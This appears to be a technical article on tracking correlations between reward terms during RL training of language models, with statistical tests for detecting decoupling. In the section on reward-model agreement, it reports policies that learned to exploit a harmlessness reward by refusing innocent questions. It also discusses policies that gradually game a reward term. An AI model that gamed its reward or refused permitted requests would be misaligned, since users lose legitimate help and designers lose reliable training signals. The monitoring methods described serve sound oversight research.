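A correlation can drift while the covariance stands still, simply because one of the terms becomes more or less variable.

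All of this applies within a prompt. The pooled covariance can also move because some prompts improve faster than others.

### Gaussian terms stay put, others do not

If the terms are jointly Gaussian (normally distributed) and the total is a weighted sum of them, every third central moment is zero. Tilting then changes the averages but not the variances, covariances or correlations.

Evolutionary biologists know this result in another form, since natural selection also reweights a population. Morrissey and Goudie (2022), in *Analytical results for directional and quadratic selection gradients for log‐linear models*, derive how selection changes Gaussian traits when fitness is an exponential function of them. By their formulas, the traits' covariances stay the same if log fitness is linear in the traits, but generally change if it is curved.

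In training, the logarithm of the reweighting factor is η times the total score, so it is curved only when the total is not a plain weighted sum of the terms. Suppose X and Y are independent Gaussian terms with a standard deviation of 1, and the designers add a bonus of c × X × Y for doing well on both. Morrissey and Goudie's formula then gives a correlation of η × c after the update, provided η × c is below 1. With c = 0.5 and η = 0.6, the correlation between X and Y rises from 0 to 0.3.

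Real reward terms are seldom Gaussian. Many are binary, and most of the rest have a minimum and a maximum. A Gaussian term can keep improving without losing variance, but a bounded term must lose variance as its average approaches the maximum. The third central moment of a binary term with average p is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when it is above. As training raises the term, its variance therefore grows until half of the rollouts earn it, then shrinks. Some correlation drift is normal for such terms, and a completely flat correlation would be more surprising.

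### Gating

A short formula describes how the correlation between gated terms drifts. Let A be 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Let B be 1 if the program passes every test and follows the layout, and 0 otherwise, so B can be 1 only if A is 1. Let pA and pB be their averages.

The product A × B is the same as B, so its average is pB, and the covariance is pB − pA × pB = pB(1 − pA). A binary term with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

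ρ = √( pB(1 − pA) / (pA(1 − pB)) )

which is also the formula that Olaleye and colleagues derive. Now suppose the policy gets better at programming while its formatting habits stay the same, with half of the correct programs following the layout at every stage:

| pA | pB | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.105 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.30 |

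The correlation falls by almost half without any gaming. It can also rise. If the policy stays at 50% correct but goes from formatting half of its correct programs to formatting 98% of them, the correlation rises from 0.58 to 0.98.

Olaleye and colleagues saw both directions in one experiment. They trained a small language model on grade-school mathematics with a reward for a correct answer, weighted 1, and a gated reward for stating it in the requested form, weighted 0.3. They used the formula to estimate the pooled correlation from the two averages, so the values are approximate:

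| Algorithm | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Olaleye and colleagues' method | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Under GDPO, the model learned to format all its correct answers, and the accuracy and format terms became identical. The other algorithm removes the variation that terms share before adding them up. If two terms are highly correlated but have unequal weights, this can give the term with the smaller weight a negative effective weight. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens above a correlation of 0.55. Under this algorithm, correct answers in the wrong format then earned the largest advantages, and the average format reward dropped from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

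Olaleye and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because it can happen even if every term measures what it should. An alarm for sudden decoupling would have correctly gone off, but the fault was in the algorithm. A heavily smoothed estimate would also have registered the decoupling late. The algorithm's own running estimate started at 0.98 and could not fall below 0.55 before step 58 unless new batches had negative correlations, but the format reward had already dropped to 0.28 by step 50.

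The correlation drifted less in their tool-calling runs, which used two reward terms, accuracy and a gated format reward. In the run they report, the running estimate of the correlation started at 0.87 and fell as low as 0.53 over 500 steps. Both experiments concern correlations between the reward terms themselves.

A reward term's definition can also cause drift without a gate. In several of Lu and Jiang's tasks, an answer earns the conciseness reward if it is shorter than the average of all training answers so far. As the policy writes shorter answers, this threshold drops, so an answer that earned the reward early in training may not earn it later. The term's correlations with the other terms can therefore change even while the policy stays the same.

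### Saturation

The gating formula also gives the highest possible correlation between any two binary terms, gated or not, when A is the one with the higher average. Suppose half of the programs pass every test. If 70% of programs follow the layout, the correlation between tests and format cannot exceed 0.65. If 99% follow it, the limit is 0.10. Learning the layout alone will therefore push the correlation towards zero, which looks like decoupling on a chart.

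The correlation estimate also comes to depend mostly on the few remaining failures. If 99% of the 512 rollouts in a batch pass the format check, only about five fail, and a different handful of failures in the next batch could reverse the correlation's sign.

Covariances shrink for the same reason, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In Lu and Jiang's run on grade-school mathematics, accuracy on test problems rose from 0.08 to 0.90 over the first 35 steps and then levelled off. Its covariance with the total averaged 0.057 during the rise and 0.009 afterwards. Their safety task is a more extreme case, since the harmlessness score averaged 0.999 before training began and its covariance with the total was zero to the precision reported. The covariance was negative on 44% of prompts, close to the 50% expected by chance.

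### Selection on a sum

Independent reward terms stay independent under exponential tilting. If the total is X + Y, then exp(η × total) is exp(η × X) times exp(η × Y), so the update reweights each term separately. Other ways of favoring high totals create a correlation between the terms, usually a negative one.

*Emerging issues in genomic selection*, on the use of genetic data in breeding, gives a small example. Four types of chromosome are equally common. One carries neither of two favorable gene variants, two carry one each, and the last carries both. Selection multiplies their shares by 1 − s, 1, 1 and 1 + s. With s = 0.4, the shares become 15%, 25%, 25% and 35%, and the covariance between the variants goes from zero to 0.15 × 0.35 − 0.25 × 0.25 = −0.01. In general, the covariance after selection is −s²/16. It is negative even though the type with both variants gains the most, because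 that type would have to gain even more for the variants to stay independent.

The correlation in this example is only −0.04, though repeated rounds could add to it. Clipping might have a similar effect in training because it limits how much an update can favor the very best rollouts, but no experiment appears to have measured this.

A hard cutoff has a much larger effect. If two independent yes-or-no terms are each satisfied by half of the rollouts, discarding every rollout that fails both leaves equal numbers that satisfy only the first term, only the second, and both. The correlation between the terms is then −0.5, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Some training pipelines keep only their better rollouts, so a team should compute correlations before any such filter. Otherwise the log may show a trade-off between two terms that are unrelated in the policy's full output.

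## Taking a baseline before and early in training

Gating, saturation and selection all change correlations even while a policy learns what its designers intended. To recognize an unusual change, an engineer needs to know each correlation's starting value and how much it tends to change in a healthy run. The starting value is easy to measure, but what it predicts about later training is less clear. The most detailed study of that question did not use reinforcement learning.

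### Two measurements

An engineer can take the first measurement before any training. The starting policy answers a few hundred prompts several times each, with the sampling temperature and length limit that training will use. The engineer scores every answer on every ungated term, then records each term's average and standard deviation and the within-prompt correlation between each pair of terms. Reserving these prompts and reusing them at later checkpoints helps because a fixed set rules out a change in the prompt mix as the cause of any drift.

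The second measurement covers the first few dozen training steps. Olaleye and colleagues recommend logging the reward terms during these steps and estimating their correlations before choosing how to combine them, though they have not tested this advice. The policy often learns easy terms such as format during this period, so the correlations are closer to those in the rest of the run. But the policy has also begun to optimize the reward, and any trick it finds within the first twenty steps becomes part of the baseline. A measurement at step zero avoids this problem, unless the model had already learned the trick in earlier training.

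Both measurements need answers from the policy itself, because the ratings that come with a public dataset can give different correlations. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated on several qualities. Helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of +0.26 in the dataset. When a model fine-tuned on the dataset wrote new answers and an automatic scorer rated them, the correlation was −0.16. For helpfulness and coherence, it was 0.64 in the dataset and 0.91 in the new answers. Both the answers and the rater changed, so it is unclear which mattered more.

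### Do correlated terms improve together?

Tsoi and Dönmez mainly wanted to know whether measurements of a starting model predict which pairs of objectives a single model can improve together. They paired helpfulness with four other qualities from HelpSteer and three from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4. They trained with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers marked better and worse, without reinforcement learning. For each pair of objectives, they trained five or six models, each with a different weight on helpfulness relative to the second objective.

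The baseline consists of two measurements taken before training. The first is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on the starting model's answers to 400 prompts, with one answer per prompt. The second is the conflict rate, which is the share of answer pairs in the training data for which the two objectives favor different answers.

| Second objective | Correlation with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
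|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 3% | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 7% | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 |
| Shorter answers (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 77% | 0 of 6 |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 16% | 0 of 5 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 18% | 0 of 5 |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 19% | 0 of 5 |

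The HelpSteer results fit the baseline fairly well. With correctness as the second objective and a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the average helpfulness score rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706. Training for shorter answers produced a clear trade-off. (The count for complexity seems to include only differences larger than the sampling error, because average helpfulness ended at least slightly above its starting value at all five weights.)

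On UltraFeedback the prediction failed. The correlations were all above 0.8, but the score for the second objective fell at every weight.

Much of this failure seems to come from length and repetition. The starting model's answers averaged 234 words, while the trained models' averaged about 600 to 970. Between 89% and 97% of the trained models' answers repeated some four-word sequence, compared with 48% at the start. Tsoi and Dönmez then had the same models answer again with a penalty on repetition. The answers shrank by more than half, and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on average. Compared with the starting model under the same penalty, honesty and instruction-following improved together with helpfulness at every weight, though truthfulness still fell. The same scorer rated both sets of answers, so the less repetitive answers may have been better, or the scorer may just give repetitive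 answers lower scores. In the HelpSteer runs, the penalty also cut length by about half, but the scores changed by less than 0.04.

Length also complicates one of the successes. When Tsoi and Dönmez dropped training examples longer than 512 tokens, about a third of the HelpSteer pairs remained. The baseline correlation between helpfulness and correctness was still 0.98, but both scores improved at only three of six weights. At the other three, the answers averaged 550 to 597 words, more than three times as long as the starting model's. An engineer could not have predicted this from the baseline, which is a reason to log length and a repetition rate alongside the reward terms.

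The correlation has two weaknesses. First, it is pooled across prompts, with one answer per prompt, so it partly reflects which prompts are easy, whereas the conflict rate compares answers to the same prompt. This difference may explain why the two measurements disagree about longer answers, where the correlation was slightly negative but human raters favored the same answer on both qualities in 77% of pairs. Second, a single network produced both scores, so any errors they share would push the correlation up. A within-prompt correlation between separately computed terms might predict more, but Tsoi and Dönmez did not test one. They also did not publish correlations for the trained models, so their study covers correlations between objectives at the start of training, not correlation drift.

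Conflicts become more common as the number of terms grows. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, compared pairs of images on five measures, one human preference and four automatic scores. Removing every pair with a conflict left 18% of the data. Five unrelated measures would all agree on about 6% of pairs, ignoring ties, so these five were positively related overall. With standard DPO, the trained model beat the starting model 78.7% of the time after training on conflict-free pairs, 66.7% on random pairs and 59.0% on conflicting pairs, averaged over six automatic metrics.

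### Agreement between reward models

Many reward terms come from separately trained reward models with arbitrary scales, and a few extreme scores can dominate a Pearson correlation. Comparing ranks avoids both problems. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, took answers from a starting model and counted how often two reward models put a pair of answers in the same order. Unrelated scores would agree on half the pairs.

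| Data | Reward terms | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails (dialogue) | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails (dialogue) | Humor, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | Humor, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit posts (summaries) | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |
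| Reddit posts (summaries) | General preference, faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.19 |

If the scores are jointly Gaussian, agreement and Pearson correlation are linked by

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

so 26% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about −0.68, and 44% to about −0.19.

These figures roughly indicated how much the weights could change the trained policy. Lee and colleagues used PPO to train a single model to follow weights stated in its prompt. On dialogue, moving the weight from helpfulness to harmlessness could turn a direct answer into a refusal. The trade-off was much smaller on summaries. When one of the terms was the general preference model, the trained policy wrote nearly identical summaries whatever the weights, and even policies trained separately for each weighting differed only slightly. But the two pairs of terms for summaries had almost the same agreement, and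 the weights had this little effect only for the pair that included the general preference model.

The comparison between the two dialogue datasets, BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, is more relevant to gaming. The correlation between harmlessness and helpfulness was practically the same on both. BeaverTails consists of harmful prompts, which a model should refuse. On HH-RLHF, policies with a high weight on harmlessness also refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded those refusals, but another harmlessness model, which Lee and colleagues had kept out of training, penalized them. So the baseline correlation did not distinguish HH-RLHF, where the policy learned to exploit the harmlessness term, from BeaverTails, where refusing was appropriate.

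A team also cannot borrow a baseline from another project because the terms have the same names. Fang and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harmlessness too, but the gradients of their two terms initially pointed in similar directions. Gradient similarity is a different measure from correlation between scores, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the choice of policy, prompts and reward models matters.

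### How far correlations move in an ordinary run

Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling runs give some idea of how much the correlations between reward terms usually drift. The team trained on two, three or four terms for 500 steps and kept a running estimate of each pair's pooled correlation.

| Number of terms | Pair | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Accuracy, format | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
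| 3 | Accuracy, format | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Accuracy, length | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Format, length | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Format, structure | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Every estimate varied over a range of about 0.3, and none of these runs collapsed, so a change of that size over several hundred steps is weak evidence that something is wrong. By comparison, in the mathematics run where the algorithm began optimizing against the format term, the correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.41 within 40 steps.

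The similarity between the rows comes mostly from the shared gate. Among the rollouts that pass it, format is always 1 and length varies little, so both terms mainly record whether the rollout passed. This is also why accuracy has almost the same correlation with length as with format.

The ranges don't reliably show how much the correlation varies from batch to batch, because the estimates are heavily smoothed. Each estimate starts with the correlation in the first batch, which has only 32 rollouts, and gives each new batch a weight of 1%. The first batch still accounts for 61% of the estimate at step 50 and 14% at step 200. The highest values in the table may therefore depend heavily on one small batch.

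The lowest values may be partly artificial too, because a batch in which any term is constant is recorded as having zero correlation. If 95% of rollouts earn the format reward independently of each other, about 19% of batches will contain no failures, each pulling the estimate towards zero. Some of the decline could therefore come from saturation and the way the code handles it. The figures also come from one task and one small model, mostly with a single random seed, so another team should treat 0.3 as an example rather than a standard.

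A baseline from the first few dozen steps will also miss changes that come later, when individual terms saturate. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in separate runs that each rewarded a single term. Answers were shortest at around step 165 in the conciseness run, while clarity peaked after step 240 in the clarity run. With some other models, clarity was close to its maximum almost immediately.

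Lu and colleagues did not report correlations between the terms, so their effect on drift can only be inferred. Clarity is a yes-or-no check for explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". Once nearly every answer passes, its correlations with other terms become unstable and eventually undefined. Conciseness compares each answer's length with the average of earlier answers, the same kind of moving threshold as in Lu and Jiang's tasks. Even after the policy stops writing shorter answers, some will beat that average and others will not, so the term keeps varying. An engineer who records each term's formula and its distance from its maximum at baseline can predict some of these changes.

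Lu and colleagues also compared the models from these single-term runs by their KL divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over answers. The accuracy and clarity models stayed close throughout, while the conciseness model moved steadily away from both. This comparison gives a useful hint about which terms change the policy in similar ways, but it requires a separate training run for each term.

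### A baseline for the running example

Suppose the company's test runner uses the required layout to find the program in each answer. An answer with the wrong layout then scores 0 on tests even if the code is good, so the layout requirement acts as an unplanned gate on the test score.

At the start, 80% of the answers follow the layout, and over the first 30 steps the figure averages 90%. For simplicity, assume that the programs themselves do not change. Within each prompt, those in the correct layout have an average test score of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of −0.60 between tests and brevity. Brevity does not depend on the layout. The company's baseline would then look roughly like this, with an invented figure for the reviewers' grades:

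| Pair | Starting policy | Steps 1–30 | Related by construction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, format | 0.60 | 0.47 | Yes: the wrong layout sets tests to 0 |
| Tests, brevity | −0.43 | −0.50 | Partly, through the layout |
| Tests, brevity (correct layout only) | −0.60 | −0.60 | No |
| Format, brevity | 0 | 0 | No |
| Brevity, length in tokens | −1 | −1 | Yes: brevity is a linear function of length |
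| Tests, reviewers' grades | 0.50 | Too few grades | No |

Two of the correlations drift even though the policy writes the same programs throughout. Once 97% of the answers follow the layout, the correlation between tests and format is 0.28 and the correlation between tests and brevity is −0.57. The second change is easy to misread because format is not one of the two terms.

Using only the answers in the correct layout removes the effect. The excluded answers' test scores don't reflect their code, so dropping them is different from keeping only high-scoring rollouts, which can create a correlation between unrelated terms. If the layout did affect brevity, the company would need to check how the excluded answers differed from the rest.

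The correlation between brevity and length is worth keeping as a check on the logging, since any value other than −1 would mean the scoring code had changed. The reviewers' grades arrive slowly, so the company should have a batch of the starting policy's programs graded before training begins.

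## Estimating the correlation and setting an alarm

The company can compare new estimates with a baseline, but a correlation computed from one batch can be far from its true value by chance. An alarm rule has to tell real change from that noise, and sudden change from the drift that ordinary learning causes. Statisticians developed most of the tests below for stock returns and climate records. Nobody appears to have tried them on reward terms, so their published error rates may not hold for training logs.

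### Sampling error

The spread of a sample correlation r depends on the true correlation, which makes estimates hard to compare. Fisher's transformation removes most of this dependence:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If the n rollouts are independent and the terms are roughly Gaussian, z is approximately normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3).

With a true correlation of 0.65 and 32 rollouts, the batch size in Olaleye and colleagues' runs, the transformed value is 0.775 and the standard error is 1/√29 ≈ 0.186. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors, between 0.411 and 1.139 on the transformed scale. This corresponds to correlations from 0.39 to 0.81, so a drop from 0.75 in one batch to 0.50 in the next is not unusual.

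To find a real change, an engineer can compare two windows of rollouts, one older and one more recent. The number needed in each window is

n = 3 + 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / difference in z)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a fall in correlation from 0.65 to 0.45, the difference in z is 0.291, so each window needs about 190 independent rollouts. That is six batches of 32, or less than half a batch of 512.

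### Rollouts that share a prompt

Rollouts of the same prompt resemble each other, so they carry less information about a pooled correlation than the same number of rollouts of different prompts. Olaleye and colleagues note that this can cut the effective sample size by up to the number of rollouts per prompt. Survey statisticians use a formula for the cases in between:

effective n = n / (1 + (G − 1) × s)

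Here G is the number of rollouts per prompt, and s runs from 0 if rollouts of the same prompt are unrelated to 1 if they all contribute the same information. With eight prompts, four rollouts each and a true correlation of 0.65, the formula gives:

| Similarity s | Effective rollouts | 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| 1 | 8 | −0.10 to 0.93 |

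In the worst case, one batch gives almost no information about the correlation. Geneticists face a similar problem with related individuals. One method compared in *A parametric bootstrap approach for computing confidence intervals for genetic correlations* also uses an effective sample size in Fisher's standard error.

Sampling several rollouts per prompt affects the within-prompt correlation less, because subtracting each prompt's average removes what its rollouts have in common. The subtraction removes one degree of freedom per prompt, so the standard error becomes 1/√(n − number of prompts − 2). Getting the same standard error as with the 190 independent rollouts above takes about 250 rollouts in groups of four, or 215 in groups of eight.

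These formulas still assume that the terms are roughly Gaussian and that every prompt has about the same correlation. A bootstrap avoids both assumptions. The engineer draws prompts from the window at random with replacement, keeps all the rollouts of each drawn prompt, and recomputes z. After a few hundred repetitions, the standard deviation of these z values is the standard error. If training goes through the prompts several times, all rollouts of a repeated prompt should be drawn together.

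### Binary, skewed and constant terms

Fisher's standard error can be much too small for binary terms. Olaleye and colleagues warn that skewed binary rewards can make the variance of a correlation several times larger than for Gaussian data. The standard large-sample formula for the variance of r shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose two binary terms have a correlation of 0.65 and the same pass rate, and a window holds 512 independent rollouts:

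| Pass rate of both terms | Variance compared with Gaussian terms | Equivalent Gaussian rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 296 |
| 80% | 2.8 times | 185 |
| 95% | 9.6 times | 53 |

A bootstrap over prompts captures most of this extra variance, provided that the window contains enough failures to resample.

For two ungated binary terms, the log odds ratio is a useful addition to the correlation:

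log odds ratio = ln((both pass × both fail) / (only the first passes × only the second passes))

For two pass/fail reward terms, the log odds ratio is computed from the numbers of rollouts that pass both terms, only the first, only the second, or neither. Unlike a correlation's maximum, its maximum doesn't depend on the pass rates, so it helps distinguish decoupling from saturation. It is undefined if any count is zero, which always happens when one term is gated on the other.

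The alarm should skip a pair if either term is constant throughout a window, and probably also if fewer than about 20 rollouts differ from either term's most common value. The number 20 is a judgment, not a published standard. The log should record when a pair is skipped, because otherwise a term that saturates could stop the monitoring of all its pairs without anyone noticing.

### Pearson or rank correlation

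Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the scores' ranks, so extreme scores have little influence on it and the scale of a reward term doesn't affect it.

Correlations of this kind have a somewhat larger standard error than Pearson's. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses a variance of (1 + 0.5r²)/(n − 3) for them on Fisher's scale. By that formula, detecting a fall from 0.65 to 0.45 takes about 15% more rollouts than with Pearson.

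The Spearman correlation of two binary terms equals their Pearson correlation exactly, because all the rollouts that pass share one rank and all those that fail share another. Many ties are a problem in less extreme cases too, according to the *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, an Indian veterinary research institute.

Pearson seems the better default because, like the policy update, it uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks. Logging Spearman as well adds almost no overhead. If Pearson changes but Spearman doesn't, the likely cause is a few extreme rollouts, which are the ones to read first.

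### Smoothing and its delay

Averaging over steps reduces noise. The most common method is an exponential moving average:

new estimate = β × old estimate + (1 − β) × correlation in the latest batch

The decay β is often 0.99, which halves the weight of each batch every 69 steps (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). After a sudden change, the average moves halfway to the new value in 69 steps and 90% of the way in about 230.

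If the batches are independent, a decay of 0.99 eventually reduces the variance of the estimate to 1/199 of a single batch's variance. But an average that starts from the first batch's value takes a long time to become that precise. Olaleye and colleagues calculate that its variance is still 38% of a single batch's at step 50, 14% at step 100, and 2.3% at step 200. A smoothed chart is therefore both noisy and slow to respond during the first hundred steps, when the policy often changes fastest.

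A decay of 0.9 has a half-life of under seven steps and divides the variance by 19. How quickly the alarm detects a change also depends on its threshold. Suppose the correlation falls from 0.65 to 0.45, each batch has 32 independent rollouts, and the alarm goes off when the average of z has moved by 3.3 of its long-run standard errors. Ignoring noise, the alarm goes off after about 7 steps with a decay of 0.9 and 17 with 0.99.

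The slower average detects a change sooner than its half-life suggests because its threshold is so tight. But that threshold corresponds to a change in the correlation of only about 0.025, and the correlations in Olaleye and colleagues' healthy runs ranged over about 0.3, so an alarm this sensitive would go off in almost every run. With enough data, deciding which real changes to ignore becomes harder than dealing with noise.

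Smoothing also does not remove bias. Sample correlations are on average slightly too close to zero. The difference is about 0.006 for 32 rollouts and a true correlation of 0.65, and it is larger for smaller groups. Computing one correlation from the pooled deviations of several steps reduces this bias.

### Comparing two windows

The simplest test compares a reference window with a recent one:

score = (z recent − z reference) / √(SE² recent + SE² reference)

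Suppose the correlation is 0.65 in the reference window and 0.45 in the recent one, with 190 independent rollouts in each. The score is −0.291 / 0.103 = −2.8. This is outside ±1.96, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but inside ±3.3, the threshold for a 0.1% rate.

The reference window can stay at the start of training or move behind the recent window. A fixed reference accumulates all the drift since the baseline, so it will eventually trigger the alarm in most healthy runs. A moving reference responds mainly to sudden changes, so it can miss a policy that gradually learns to game a term. A team could run both, with a much higher threshold for the fixed one.

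Another remedy is to ignore changes below a chosen size. *Change point analysis of second order characteristics in non-stationary time series* (2015) tests whether a correlation has changed by more than some amount δ instead of whether it has changed at all. In the two-window test, the engineer can subtract a margin from the size of the difference before dividing by the standard error. Earlier healthy runs are the best guide to choosing the margin.

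### Cumulative-sum tests

A two-window test needs a date at which to split the data. Wied, Krämer and Dehling (2012), in *Testing for a change in correlation at an unknown point in time*, avoid this by trying every date. For a series of T pairs of observations, their procedure is:

1. Compute the correlation of the first j observations, for every j from 2 to T.
2. Subtract the correlation of the whole series from each and take absolute values.
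3. Multiply each difference by j/√T, which plays down the noisy early estimates.
4. Take the largest result and multiply it by a scaling factor D, which depends on how much the data fluctuate.

The result is the test statistic:

Q = D × max over j of (j / √T) × |correlation of first j − correlation of all T|

If the true correlation is constant, Q has approximately the same distribution in large samples as the largest distance from zero reached by a Brownian bridge, a random path that begins and ends at zero. Galeano and Wied (2012), in *Multiple break detection in the correlation structure of random variables*, give the 5% critical value as 1.358.

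Suppose a log holds 800 independent rollouts, with a correlation of 0.65 in the first 400 and 0.45 in the rest. The correlation of the whole series is about 0.55, so the difference at j = 400 is 0.10. Multiplying by 400/√800 gives 1.41. For Gaussian data, D is roughly 1/(1 − 0.55²) = 1.43, so Q is about 2.0 and the test detects the change. The j at which the maximum occurs estimates when the change occurred. The rollouts in a batch have no natural order, so with real logs it makes sense to compute the differences only at the ends of batches.

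Wied and colleagues simulated changes from 0.5 to 0.7 in heavy-tailed data. They adjusted the thresholds so that the false-alarm rate was 5%, and counted how often the test detected the change:

| Observations | Change halfway | Change after a quarter | Change that reverses after half the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31% | 26% | 10% |
| 500 | 59% | 49% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 73% | 42% |
| 2,000 | 97% | 93% | 75% |

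The last column matters for training because a policy may learn a trick and later drop it. The test is also less reliable when terms are highly correlated, and gated terms often have correlations as high as 0.9. At a constant correlation of 0.9, the test with the unadjusted threshold gave a false alarm 14% of the time with 200 observations and about 5% of the time with 1,000.

#### Monitoring while training runs

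The original test looks back at a complete series. Wied and Galeano (2012), in *Monitoring correlation change in a sequence of random variables*, adapted it to data that are still arriving. They treat the first m observations as a baseline and compare them with the k observations since:

V = D × (k / √m) × (correlation of the k new observations − correlation of the baseline)

In its simplest form, the procedure stops when the absolute value of V exceeds c × (1 + k/m). The constant c depends on how long monitoring will last, and is 1.56 if monitoring lasts as long as the baseline and 2.00 if it lasts four times as long. These values limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period to about 5%, whereas a two-window test at the 5% level has that chance at every check.

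With a baseline of 500 rollouts and an immediate fall from 0.65 to 0.45, V crosses the threshold after about 126 new rollouts, ignoring noise. If the fall comes after 250 new rollouts, V takes another 189 to cross, because the threshold has risen by then and keeps rising. Wied and Galeano also found later changes harder to detect in simulations. They raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.75 with a baseline of 500 and monitored another 500 observations. The procedure detected every change that came after 25 observations, but only 74% of those that came after 250.

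They also tried a threshold that starts much lower, to detect early changes sooner. When the change came after 25 observations, it reduced the median stopping time from 160 observations to 124. But the false-alarm rate rose to between 11% and 17%, compared with 5% to 8% for the simple threshold.

A detector that also searches over possible dates for the change can shorten the delay. *A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection* (2018) found that such a detector did substantially better than two alternatives when the correlation changed halfway through monitoring.

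#### Changing averages and spreads

The tests by Wied and coauthors assume that the averages and variances of both series stay nearly constant. Training violates this assumption because it aims to raise the average reward. Subtracting each prompt's average at each step removes most of the change in averages. Dividing each step's deviations by their standard deviation reduces the change in variances, unless the term is close to saturation, when it magnifies noise. *Change Point Analysis of Correlation in Non-stationary Time Series* (2018) takes a more formal approach, estimating the changing averages and variances from the data and using a bootstrap to set the threshold.

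Testing correlations is still safer than testing covariances here. Wied and colleagues applied their test to the daily returns of American and German stock indexes from 2004 to 2006 and found no change in correlation. A similar test for covariances detected a change, as did a test of the German index's variance. In a training run, a reward term that is merely saturating could set off a covariance alarm in the same way.

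### Summaries of the whole matrix

With more than two or three terms, you can watch the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix instead of every pair. The matrix holds all the pairwise correlations, with ones on its diagonal. After every term is scaled to the same spread, the eigenvalues measure how much of the terms' joint variation lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For K terms, they add up to K. If the smallest is close to zero, at least one term is almost a weighted sum of the others.

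For two terms, the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is one minus the absolute value of the correlation. This eigenvalue was 0.355 for the average matrix in Olaleye and colleagues' two-term tool-calling run. With three terms it was 0.196, because the format and length terms were nearly duplicates.

The smallest eigenvalue detects coupling well but can miss decoupling. In the three-term matrix, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.64 with each of the other two terms. If both correlations fell to zero, the smallest eigenvalue would still be 0.196, since format and length would be as redundant as before, but the largest would fall from 2.40 to 1.80. An engineer who charts eigenvalues should therefore chart at least these two.

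Comparing the matrix directly with a reference is more reliable. In *Online Window-Limited Change Detection in Correlation Structure*, Gao, Xie and Li (2025) subtract the reference correlation of each pair from its recent correlation and square the difference. One version of their detector sums the squares, which suits changes that affect many pairs. Another takes the largest square, which suits changes in a few pairs and also identifies the pair that changed most. They recommend running both when the type of change is unknown.

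In their simulations with 50 variables, the summing version took 47 observations to detect a rise in correlation from 0 to 0.5 when every pair changed, and 76 when a quarter of the pairs did. A reward with seven terms has far fewer pairs to add up, so summing would probably help less. *A nonparametric test for a constant correlation matrix* (Wied, 2012) extends the cumulative-sum test to whole matrices, but again assumes constant averages and variances.

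Shrinkage, another common treatment of correlation matrices, does not seem suited to an alarm. It pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix, usually one with no correlations. This reduces noise when there are many variables and few observations, but a reward has few terms and a window has hundreds of rollouts, so there is little to gain. The pull can also be very strong. In Olaleye and colleagues' two-term runs, the standard Ledoit–Wolf method lowered the largest estimated correlation from 0.87 to 0.37. The amount of shrinkage depends on the data, so a change in it could look like a decoupling.

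### The cost of watching many pairs

K reward terms form K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, so seven terms form 21. Testing each pair at each of 500 steps makes 10,500 tests. If each test has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a run where nothing has changed would produce 10.5 false alarms on average. These would tend to cluster, because successive windows share most of their rollouts.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false alarm in the run, each test's false-alarm rate is about 0.0005%, which raises the threshold from 3.3 to about 4.6 standard errors. Detecting the fall from 0.65 to 0.45 with 80% power then takes about 700 independent rollouts per window, compared with about 410 at the 0.1% rate and 190 at the 5% rate. The correction is also stricter than necessary when windows overlap.

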